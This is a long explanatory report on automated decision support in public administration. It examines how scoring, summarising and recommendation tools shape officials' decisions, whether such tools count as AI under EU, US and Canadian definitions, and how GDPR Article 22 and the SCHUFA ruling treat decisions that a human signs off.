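# Automated Decision Support in Government: When It Counts as AI, and How It Causes Harm When an Official Signs Off

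## What is automated decision support, and what is left to the official?

Automated decision support is the use of software to help a public official decide a case. When someone applies for a benefit, a visa or a place in a care programme, for example, software might gather the records, work out an amount, or rank or summarise the application before an official makes the decision. The decision is formally the official's own, and any software whose output the official uses in making it is a decision support tool. If the software's output becomes the outcome without anyone acting on the case, the decision is fully automated.

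Canada's federal government uses the term "partial automation" for decision-making that involves both software and an official. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the term broadly, to software that shows an officer a score, summary or recommendation, software that settles an intermediate question before the officer decides, and software that makes the final decision for an officer to review.

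### One claim, from application to letter

Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, is a 58-year-old office cleaner whose hours have been cut by a back injury. She applies to her country's benefits agency for a disability allowance and some help at home.

Software assembles Petrie's file. It pulls her earnings from the tax office, her address from the population register and her medical history from the public hospital. It leaves out her physiotherapist's letter because she sent it as a photograph, which the software cannot read. Nobody chose to exclude the letter from her case, but someone chose years earlier which sources the agency would connect and in what formats. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes decision support in general as a series of such human choices about which data to use, how to process them and what to do with the result.

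The output will appear on the official's screen as a weekly amount, a suggested care level of two out of five, a red mark for possible fraud, and a half-page summary of the file. The red mark also moves the claim into a slower queue, so Petrie is waiting longer than her neighbour before anyone has opened her file.

When the official opens the claim, he may telephone Petrie, order a medical examination, read the underlying records or change any figure on the screen, but he has forty claims to process that day. The form already shows the amount and the care level, and he can accept both with one click. Changing either would be an override, a decision that departs from the tool's output. At this agency, he must give written reasons for an override, and a supervisor reads them. The official looks into the red mark, finds that the tax record lists an employer Petrie left two years ago, and clears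 the mark. He then signs off, which is the formal act of making the decision. His sign-off covers everything on the form, although he investigated only the item in red.

Finally, Petrie is sent a letter that software builds from stock paragraphs matching the codes on the form. It states the amount and the care level but doesn't mention the physiotherapist's letter. She therefore has no reason to suspect that the official never saw the physiotherapist's letter, which is the point she would most want to raise on appeal.

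The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a real process much like this, using software it calls Automated Decision Support. According to a PsychArmor (2022) guide for veterans' organisations, the software looks for medical evidence and, if it finds enough, marks the claim "ready for decision" and routes it to a rating official. If it finds too little, it requests a medical examination or drafts the request for a claims processor to review. Staff also get a summary document. According to a companion guide from PsychArmor (2022), this document lists the outcome the software determined for each condition claimed, so the official sees the software's result along with the evidence. Staff also divide the work among themselves, and the department's inspector general, VA OIG (2025), describes claims processors who gather evidence and enter the data that generate the award and the letter.

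The VA has gone further for some survivors' benefits, using a single automated process to create the decision, the award and the notification letter, according to the VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The VA OIG reported that at least 8,000 of those decisions or letters left out findings in the survivor's favour.

### Four kinds of tool

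Petrie's screen combined four kinds of software, and they leave the official with rather different jobs.

A calculator applies eligibility rules to figures, which leaves the official mostly to check whether the inputs are right and the rule fits the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes Australia's Robodebt scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The Canadian guide leaves simple calculators out of its scope on the ground that they do not replace judgement, but an official who signs a wrong sum has still relied on a tool.

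A risk score helps an agency choose whom to check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and an official reviews the high-risk ones. The official decides each case on its evidence but has no say in which cases are sent for review.

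Other tools recommend a level of service. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool uses what an assessor records about an older person to place that person in a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes the tool's method as a "rules-based algorithm". The official can accept the level or, if the agency allows it, choose a different one.

The fourth kind summarises a file or drafts a document. The VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) describes a summary sheet that the VA introduced for claims about high blood pressure, which picks out evidence from a veteran's electronic folder. A summary formally leaves the whole decision to the official, but how much it leaves in practice depends on whether the official also reads the file.

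### Scores, flags and mistakes

A risk score is a number that ranks a person or a case by the estimated chance of some outcome, such as fraud. The agency sets a cut-off score, called a threshold, and any case above it gets a flag, which sends it to an official for checking. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the British tool's algorithm gives each claimant a score, and staff review those above the threshold.

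The agency has to decide where to set the threshold, because the data do not determine it. If the agency lowers the threshold, officials check more people, catch more fraud and delay more honest claimants. The decision depends partly on how many staff are available to do the checks.

Petrie's claim was a false positive, meaning the tool flagged it although nothing was wrong with it. The opposite mistake is a fraudulent claim that scores below the threshold and goes through. Officials who see only flagged cases will never learn about those claims, so it helps to check some unflagged cases too. The DWP does this by mixing a randomly chosen control group into the referrals. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that, on this comparison, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

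That is real evidence that the score carries information, but it has two limits. First, the department counts a referral as correct when the official goes on to refuse payment, so an honest claimant who was wrongly refused would count as a success for the model. Second, the tool's accuracy depends on the base rate, meaning how common fraud is among all the people it scores. When fraud is rare, nearly everyone scored is honest, and even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than true ones. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimated the fraud and error in them at between zero and £60 million. If random checks find little fraud, a tool can find it at three times the rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

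### Holding the pen and settling the outcome

The person the law names as the decision-maker has formal authority, while whatever settles the result has practical influence. In a small office with paper files, the official usually has both. A tool can leave the official with formal authority but less practical influence, whether or not a rule requires the official to follow its output.

In Australian aged care, officials called assessment delegates decide, under the Aged Care Act, which level of home support a person receives. But documents that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that delegates must follow prescribed criteria and methods, which for home support means the assessment tool's algorithm. The algorithm therefore fixes the level before the delegate signs. Guidance for November 2025 told assessors not to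 use the override function to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4, though they could still use it for a few other purposes, such as short-term or residential care. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported in October 2026 that assessors still could not replace the automated result.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling tool to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that heavy workloads, thin training and vague guidance made this hard, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, relays a warning that officials may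 "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make a proper one. Rubber-stamping means signing off without a real assessment of the case. Officials may also trust the machine too much, which is known as automation bias. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under this sort of influence.

An agency can also design a tool to have less influence on the official. The DWP employee who reviews an advance sees no risk score and is not told that the model referred the case. Because some cases are referred at random as a control group, the employee can infer little from receiving one. The model therefore mainly influences which cases are reviewed.

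Systems also differ in how often a person must act. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the outcome takes effect. The alternative is to let cases proceed while someone watches for exceptions. The DWP's arrangement mixes the two, though its wording somewhat obscures this. The department states that there is "always a human intervention and decision", but elsewhere in the same documents it refers to requests that are "approved automatically". These statements can both be true if the first concerns only the flagged requests. The mixture seems defensible here because claimants want the outcome that no person reviews. It would be much harder to defend if the software refused people automatically and officials reviewed only the approvals.

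An official can also act on an exception only if somebody notices it. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with what a claimant declared, or when there are signs of hardship that no document records. It warns that a system may have no way to hand such a case over. Petrie's missing letter is such an exception, and nothing on the screen would have drawn attention to it.

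Acting on every case takes time. In Meyer's example, an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a person needs several minutes for each. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) therefore calls for formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and possibly lighter methods where it is low.

### Why governments use the tools, and why they keep a person

The most obvious reason agencies automate is the volume of cases. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). According to the VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, the VA began automating blood pressure claims because it expected a surge in claims after Congress passed the PACT Act, a 2022 law on veterans' exposure to toxic substances.

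Before the DWP had its model and other data-driven controls, every Universal Credit claimant had to attend an appointment in person to get an advance. The DWP argues that checking everyone would waste staff time and burden honest claimants. It reports that requests the model flags and an official then approves take a median of only one day longer than requests that no fraud control picks out. It also says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. These figures are the department's own, but its comparison with the old appointments is fair. Most claimants probably face less scrutiny with the tool than they would without it.

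Automated decision support is also meant to make decisions more consistent. The law firm Osler's *Government of Canada’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) summarises the aims of Canada's directive, which took effect that year, as lower risk and more efficient, accurate and consistent decisions. The case for consistency assumes that unaided officials treat like cases differently. Some evidence supports this. VA inspectors found inaccurate and inconsistent determinations in 16 of 60 blood pressure claims, according to a passage reproduced by OrangeSlices AI. The officials disagreed about matters as basic as which blood pressure reading predominated. They had the summary sheet, however, so the finding shows that officials vary and that this tool did not eliminate the variation, but not how they would have done without it. The DWP has published an analysis of how benefit sanction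 rates vary between jobcentres, but those differences can come from the claimants as well as the staff.

Every override by an official makes the results less uniform, and the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gave "consistent and equitable outcomes" as a reason for limiting overrides. If all the delegates follow the algorithm, two people with the same recorded answers get the same level, even if that level is wrong.

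Governments keep a person in the process partly to catch such mistakes. The EDPS says people increasingly regard human involvement as a necessary safeguard against bias and misclassification, and the DWP calls its reviewers the "ultimate safeguard". A person can also hear an explanation that the form has no field for. Governments also keep a person involved partly to provide reassurance. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported that assurance in July 2026, along with a congresswoman's statement that some VA employees had seen claims technology produce incorrect information.

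Whether the person adds accuracy is less certain than these statements imply. Meyer writes that research on aided decisions has fairly consistently found that a human with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. The VA's summary sheet also shows a practical difficulty. Staff who use the sheet must still search the evidence themselves, so it saves them little time if they search in full, and the inspectors found that the sheets had not reduced the burden of manual review. Skipping the search saves a good deal of time, but the official then decides the claim on whatever evidence the software picked out.

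## Does a tool that only advises count as artificial intelligence?

A tool that only advises can count as artificial intelligence (AI), depending on the definition. Some definitions are based on technique, meaning how the software produces its output, and others on function, meaning what an agency uses the output for. The calculator that produced Joan Petrie's weekly amount and the model that produced her red mark gave the same official their results on the same form, so a definition based on function treats them alike. One based on technique may cover only the model.

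Whether a tool counts as AI affects which legal duties apply to it. Under the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, the developer of a high-risk AI system must manage its risks, document it, use suitable data and monitor it after release. These duties don't apply to software that isn't AI, however much depends on its output. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the first condition for a high-risk classification is that the system is an AI system.

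### The seven elements

The most influential definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which published it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The AI Act follows the revised wording closely. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the Act's definition into seven elements: the system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt, has objectives, makes inferences, produces outputs, and influences its surroundings.

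The requirements that a system be machine-based and influence its surroundings exclude almost no software. The list of outputs excludes little more, and it explicitly includes "recommendations" alongside predictions, content and decisions. The Commission's example is a recruitment system that suggests a candidate, whom people then evaluate. If the employer applied the suggestion automatically, it would become a decision, but the system meets the definition either way. Petrie's suggested care level is a recommendation, her risk score is a prediction and the half-page summary is content. None of them falls outside the definition merely because an official signs afterwards.

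Under the Commission's reading, a tool can meet the autonomy element even if an official must sign off on every output. A system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified, even when a person typed in all the data. Only software that people operate by hand throughout fails this element.

Adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning while in use, is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" have it. An agency that trains a fraud model once and never updates it still has an AI system. Most advisory tools also meet the requirement of having objectives, which can be explicit, as when a developer sets a model to predict past fraud findings with as few errors as possible, or implicit in the training data.

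The remaining condition, inference, decides nearly every case. The Commission calls it an "indispensable condition". An AI system infers how to generate its outputs, and the Commission takes this to refer mainly to the building phase. A learned model qualifies because a program fitted its rules or weights to data on past cases. Systems that use what the Act calls "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" also qualify. These include expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have encoded.

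### What the Commission leaves out

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This covers ordinary rules-based systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of expert systems, whose rules people also wrote. The Commission gives early medical diagnosis systems as a prominent example of AI, yet later in the same guidelines it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The distinction is presumably between software that combines encoded rules to reach conclusions nobody spelled out and software that follows a fixed sequence of steps. A benefits engine with several thousand interacting rules could plausibly be either.

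The Commission adds its own exclusions. It excludes basic data processing, which covers sorting and filtering a database, ordinary spreadsheets, and charts that describe figures without recommending anything. It also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that scores positions by a formula its programmers wrote, and very simple predictors, even if they technically learn from data. The Commission's example of such a predictor is one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

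The most important exclusion for public agencies concerns logistic regression, a common way to build a risk score. Statisticians used the method long before anyone marketed it as AI. It adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability. The total is z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x is a fact and each b a weight, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A program finds the weights that best fit past cases.

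In a passage on "mathematical optimisation", the Commission excludes from the definition systems that improve on or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It concedes that these models can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the passage excludes systems based on logistic regression outright. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) was more careful, saying that such methods "could" fall out of scope. It expected organisations to welcome that, but found no obvious logic connecting the Commission's examples.

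The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the passage the other way. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it limits the exclusion to its context, software that makes calculations run better. The Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models", and the ICCL argues that a regression applied to benefit claims falls into the second category. The Act lists assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. The ICCL also points to recital 12, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and says that any one of these is enough. In its view, how long people have used a method should be irrelevant. Shrishak (2025), a senior fellow at the ICCL, makes the same case in *EU's AI Act* and adds that the best thing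 about the guidelines is that they aren't binding.

The ICCL has the stronger argument on the Act's wording, though its use of the contrast about "decision making models" is a stretch. The sentence drawing that contrast concerns systems that adjust themselves automatically, and an agency can fit a regression once and never update it. The ICCL's position has better support elsewhere in the guidelines, where the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as a standard case of machine learning. A logistic regression fitted to past fraud findings matches that description. The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025 and kept the disputed passage in the version dated July 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question, so an agency that treats its regression as exempt is taking a legal risk.

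### The United States and Canada

US federal policy also classifies a tool by its technique, but the line is clearer. In an April 2025 memorandum to agencies, the White House budget office (OMB) interpreted the statutory definition of AI as excluding systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" and software that only repeats a practice it has observed. Under the memorandum, "no system should be considered too simple" to qualify, which rules out the main argument in the European dispute. The size of the model and the amount of training data don't matter. The definition also covers systems "with and without human oversight", so an official's sign-off doesn't take a tool outside it.

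Once a tool counts as AI, its function helps determine which safeguards apply. OMB requires testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact AI", whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects. It presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use its output as a principal basis for deciding on benefits or detecting fraud in government services. An agency could still argue that a score is not a principal basis for a decision if an official glances at it among other evidence.

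Canada classifies these tools by what they do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, and the test in the Government of Canada guide is whether a system "assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought". The guide lists techniques ranging from rules and regression to neural networks. It covers rules that staff developed from their own experience but excludes rules that the law states outright, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying them takes no judgement. The guide also excludes simple calculators, which leaves something of a gap, since an agency can misread the law when it writes the formula.

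The word "recommend" caused confusion in an earlier version of the directive, which covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* reports that departments were unsure which tools this included, although officials had meant it to cover any automated system that influences the decision-making process. The current text refers instead to making an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client".

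The broader wording affects which systems need an assessment. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), the immigration department's answer to a member of parliament, lists seven systems for which the department had published the impact assessments that the directive requires. It marks three of them as not using AI, including one that sorts work permit applications and makes favourable findings on eligibility. Those three would have needed no assessment under a technique test.

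Some American legislators have drafted similar definitions. EPIC's *What's in a name?* (2022), a survey by a US privacy group, includes a Washington State bill, SB 5116, which covered software that agencies use to "automate, aid, or replace" decisions affecting people's welfare or rights. The bill had a separate category for an "automated support decision system", which informs a human decision-maker. It excluded spreadsheets and calculators, but only as examples of tools that do not aid such decisions. A District of Columbia bill combined the two approaches, covering decisions about "important life opportunities" only where they rested in significant part on machine learning, AI or similar techniques.

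### One tool, built four ways

Suppose a benefits agency wants to choose which housing awards an official should review. It uses three yes-or-no facts about each claimant: whether declared earnings differ from the tax record, whether the claimant moved in the past year, and whether more than two years have passed since the last review.

A fixed-rule version of the tool flags every award with both an earnings mismatch and a recent move. In a points version, experienced staff set the values at three points for a mismatch, two for a move and one for an overdue review, and the tool flags any award with five points or more.

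For the logistic regression, a program fits the weights to the results of past reviews. Suppose it produces z = −4 + 2.0 × mismatch + 1.2 × move + 0.6 × overdue, where each fact is 1 if true and 0 if not. A claimant with a mismatch and a recent move has a z of −0.8, which gives a probability of about 31%. A claimant with a mismatch and an overdue review has a z of −1.4, which gives about 20%. The agency flags everyone above 25%.

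Boosted trees are a more elaborate learned model. A program builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors the earlier trees left, and adds up their results. The method can detect combinations of factors that a simple weighted sum misses, but it is much harder to interpret.

| Version | EU AI Act | US federal memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Not AI | Not AI | Covered, unless the law itself states the rule |
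| Hand-set points | Not AI | Not AI | Covered |
| Logistic regression | Disputed | AI | Covered |
| Boosted trees | AI | AI | Covered |

The fixed rules, the points and the regression flag the same people. All three refer a claimant to an official if there is both a mismatch and a recent move, but not if there is only one of those. Boosted trees trained on the same three facts might well produce the same list. The EU and US classifications therefore depend on where the rule came from, which neither the claimant nor the official can tell from the screen.

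The points version might also count as AI. Staff often set points after an analyst has shown them which facts predicted problems in the past. If they simply rounded the regression's weights to three, two and one, the points came from the data even though people entered them. It would then be hard to argue that people "solely" defined the rules, or that the tool has "only" human-defined rules. Whether the tool is AI would depend on old emails about how the agency picked the points.

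### How many risky tools are not AI?

The gap between the tests would hardly matter if nearly all the consequential tools in government were learned models. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was true in the Australian state of New South Wales. They used a survey done for the state's ombudsman, which asked every department, agency and local council to list software that fully or partly automates decisions affecting the public. The survey and the ombudsman's own follow-up produced a list of 266 named systems. Police systems were outside the ombudsman's remit. The researchers removed the councils' systems and those that agencies were only planning or had already dropped, leaving 163.

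One researcher then classified each system from a short written description. To assess risk, the researcher used the state's AI Assessment Framework, which has six indicators of "potential elevated risk", such as directly influencing an administrative decision or handling sensitive information. Any one indicator is enough. To decide whether a system was AI, the researcher used the EU definition as the Commission interprets it, because the state's own definition was too loose to apply to brief descriptions. The researcher rated one question at a time, with gaps between the rounds, to avoid being swayed by earlier answers.

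The descriptions allowed an answer to both questions for 113 systems:

| | Not AI | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Not elevated risk | 34 | 30 | 64 |

Of the 49 systems of potentially elevated risk, 29 (59%) were not AI. The state's framework is compulsory only for AI, so by this count it would miss more of these systems than it covered. About 40% of the AI systems were of potentially elevated risk, compared with 46% of the others. The samples are too small for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that AI was a useful marker of risk.

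The non-AI group included a partly automated decision tree that the prison service uses to classify inmates, a tool for managing defendants in the state's drug court, and a tool for processing food business licences in bulk. Most systems in the original survey left the final decision to a person, so these are largely decision support tools as this report uses the term.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. Bello y Villarino and colleagues had a second person rate the risk of 34 randomly chosen systems, and the two raters agreed on 18 of them, or 53%. The researchers compare this with the 33% expected by chance among three possible answers, though chance agreement would be higher if one answer were more common than the others. Most of the disagreements were mild: in 11 of the 16, one rater gave an answer and the other could not tell, which had little effect on the findings. The raters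 contradicted each other on four systems, three of which were chatbots. The 59% also depends on the AI ratings, which nobody double-checked.

The study also followed the Commission on regression, so some of the systems it classed as non-AI would count as AI under the ICCL's reading. There probably wouldn't be many, because agencies had described more than 20 of the systems in terms such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees". The study's findings about "risk" are also limited, because the researchers did not examine whether any of the systems had harmed anyone, and they acknowledge that agencies may have built and monitored all of them with great care. Still, the study establishes fairly well that plenty of software without AI operates in sensitive areas.

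### Chinook

Canada's Chinook software shows that a tool can be hard to classify even after years of litigation. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed the Microsoft Excel-based tool in 2018 for the growing number of applications to visit, study or work in the country. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), it shows information from the department's main case system in one view, where officers previously had to click through several screens. A sample study in December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18–30%.

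The department insists that Chinook is not AI, saying the software has no built-in decision-making algorithms and neither makes nor recommends decisions. But officers can enter keywords and "indicators" that alert colleagues to a trend, a concern or a reason to process an application quickly, such as a wedding. The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) describes another module that offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant.

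Under the EU and US definitions, the department is very likely right, because displaying records, matching keywords that people chose and offering stock paragraphs is basic data processing by human-defined rules. Canada's own test supports the opposite conclusion, since the Government of Canada guide lists "presenting information from multiple sources to an officer" as an example of an activity in scope. Chinook may still be exempt, because the directive applies only to systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. IRCC said it would carry out an impact assessment anyway, though Chinook was not among the seven systems it listed in 2023.

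The courts have used both labels. In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur challenged the refusal of his work permit, partly because of Chinook. Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence" but held that this made no difference. A visa officer had made the decision, and the court would judge whether it was reasonable "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". IRCC has since complained that judges link Chinook to AI despite the department's public statements, but it also cites the ruling's conclusion with approval.

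Later judges mostly kept the approach but stopped calling the software AI. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces the line of cases. In *Raja*, the court found no evidence that the software had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the court set aside a refusal that consisted largely of boilerplate, apparently from Chinook, because the reasons were illogical. The applicant also won in *Khosravi*, where the judge noted that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the file. Karas and Asadi prefer to call Chinook an automated decision support tool.

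*Mehrara* contains the closest look at the Chinook software. An officer refused an Iranian woman's application to study management in Canada, partly because the plan did not seem a logical step in her career. Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with her detailed explanation. He found no link between that failure and Chinook, which he called "in essence an information management system". *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the case from Administrative Law Matters, agrees that Chinook "probably should not be described as artificial intelligence".

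The judgment also shows why the label can mislead. Some of Chinook's risk indicators can come from another program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which IRCC marks as using AI. That program searches past applications for patterns that preceded fraud or other trouble. Evidence before the court described a firewall and an anti-bias process between the patterns the program finds and the indicators officers see, and Mehrara's file had no indicators. But an officer could still be looking at a plain spreadsheet whose most important cell came from a learned model. Justice Battista warned that the department's daily deletion of everything Chinook generates "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present.

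The argument over whether Chinook was AI did little for the applicants, who won when the officer's reasons were bad and lost when they could not show what the software had done. The label may matter more outside court. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration firm, objects that the government presents such systems as operational support, as if they needed less transparency and consultation because an officer makes the final decision. It argues that sorting, flagging and summarising files shape the officer's reasoning before that decision.

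### AI only, or all automation?

There is a serious case for rules that apply only to AI. A learned model can be opaque. An official can read the fixed rules in the housing example in ten seconds, but nobody can read several hundred boosted trees and say why they picked out one claimant. Some models also change as they take in new data, so last year's test may no longer describe them. AI can also do tasks that agencies could never write rules for, such as summarising a medical file. Bello y Villarino and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a multi-government scientific review, and an Australian government paper both treat autonomy, adaptability and inscrutability as reasons for special rules. And if the rules also cover simpler tools, so that every spreadsheet needs an impact assessment, staff will spend their time on paperwork for harmless tools and may do the important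 assessments badly.

These arguments support extra checks for AI better than they support exempting other systems from checks. Speed and scale come from automation in general. A wrong formula can affect every claimant in a country overnight, and Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm using simple arithmetic. Most of what AI frameworks require, such as checking the data, testing before launch and monitoring results, would also make sense for a rules-based system. Simple rules can also be opaque, because an agency can keep them secret or bury them in old code that no current employee understands.

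A rule that applies only to AI also gives agencies a reason to avoid calling a system AI. Under the New South Wales framework, that label means more work for the public servants who run the system and possibly an outside review. They are supposed to include doubtful cases, but the people who decide those cases are the ones who would have to do the extra work. Bello y Villarino and colleagues describe this incentive but do not document an agency that deliberately mislabelled a tool. They also worry that agencies may keep crude rules-based software, even where a learned model would give better results, because the old system brings no new duties. A supplier can also add AI to an existing product in an update without the agency noticing that the product now counts as AI.

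EPIC suggests a workable compromise in which a broad general definition is combined with additional rules for technologies that need different treatment. It accepts that organisations with simple tools would have to comply, because a less complex system is not necessarily less harmful or more accurate. This seems the better design for decision support in government. A tool's use would determine whether an agency has to assess it, and its technique would determine which tests to run. A learned model would need checks on its training data and its error rates for different groups, while a lawyer would need to compare each rule in a fixed set with the statute. The burden of compliance remains a fair objection, and Canada tries to limit it by excluding rules that the law states outright. Canadian immigration officials already work with both kinds of tool. A government answer on openparliament.ca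 (2024) describes the department's use of AI alongside "other non-AI-based automated decision support systems", which together sort applications, flag possible risks and approve routine cases. A ministerial briefing note, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), says "Our tools do not refuse applications" and leaves refusals to officers.

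## Does a human signature take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions?

A signature alone usually doesn't take a decision outside these rules, but one that follows a genuine assessment often does. Whether a decision is automated is a separate question from whether the tool behind it is AI. Joan Petrie's weekly amount came from a calculator, which neither the EU nor the US definition treats as AI. If the agency had posted her the result without involving an official, the EU's restrictions on automated decisions would still have applied. Her red mark came from a learned model, which is generally AI, but those restrictions may not apply to it because an official looked into the mark and cleared it.

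Laws differ on when an official's signature takes a decision outside the rules. Under EU and British data protection law, it depends on what the official actually did. Under the EU's AI Act, it depends mainly on what the tool is for, and under the American rules, on how much the tool's output mattered.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a disability allowance does. The article covers fixed formulas as well as profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

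A fully automated decision is still lawful if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. Public bodies mostly need such a law. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as Petrie's medical history, where the agency needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

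In 2018, the EU's data protection regulators adopted joint guidelines rejecting a literal reading of "solely," which would let an agency escape Article 22 by having someone click a button. Under the guidelines, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatically generated profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

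By that standard, Petrie's official was genuinely involved when he investigated the red mark, but probably not when he accepted the amount and the care level with one click. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to change a jobseeker's category had a different problem, because it is hard to argue that they still had authority over the decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not have changed how much an official must do to take a decision outside the article.

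### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 seems to cover only the last step, where the official signs. In a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered what happened before that step. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the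 CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU started from the wording of Article 22, which applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure". The judges read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.

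The judges dealt with the "solely" requirement in one paragraph. They found it was met because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question had described the score as automatically produced. They did not examine whether anyone at the bank had studied OQ's application. Since they treated the score as the decision, they looked for human involvement at SCHUFA rather than at the bank.

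The bank's conduct mattered for the remaining requirement, that the decision have a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", so the bank drew "strongly" on the score, which played a "determining role" in the outcome. SCHUFA had therefore made an automated decision about OQ when it produced the score.

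The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory act, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could not get one from the bank either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and splitting the work between two companies would have defeated that right.

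The result is a prohibition, which applies without the person having to invoke it, unless one of the three exceptions is available.

### What *SCHUFA* leaves open for public bodies

The ruling plainly matters to a benefits agency that buys scores from an outside company and refuses nearly everyone who scores badly. Its effect is less clear when the agency runs its own model. The CJEU stressed that its case involved three parties and that a narrow reading would leave a gap in legal protection between them. When a single agency runs the model and makes the decision, a claimant knows whom to ask. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who owns the software, and an agency can use an official's signature to avoid the rules as easily as a credit company can use a bank's final decision. The broad reading seems better, though an agency could reasonably argue that the ordinary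 test of meaningful involvement already covers its case. The CJEU also framed its answer around contracts, and welfare payments are not contracts.

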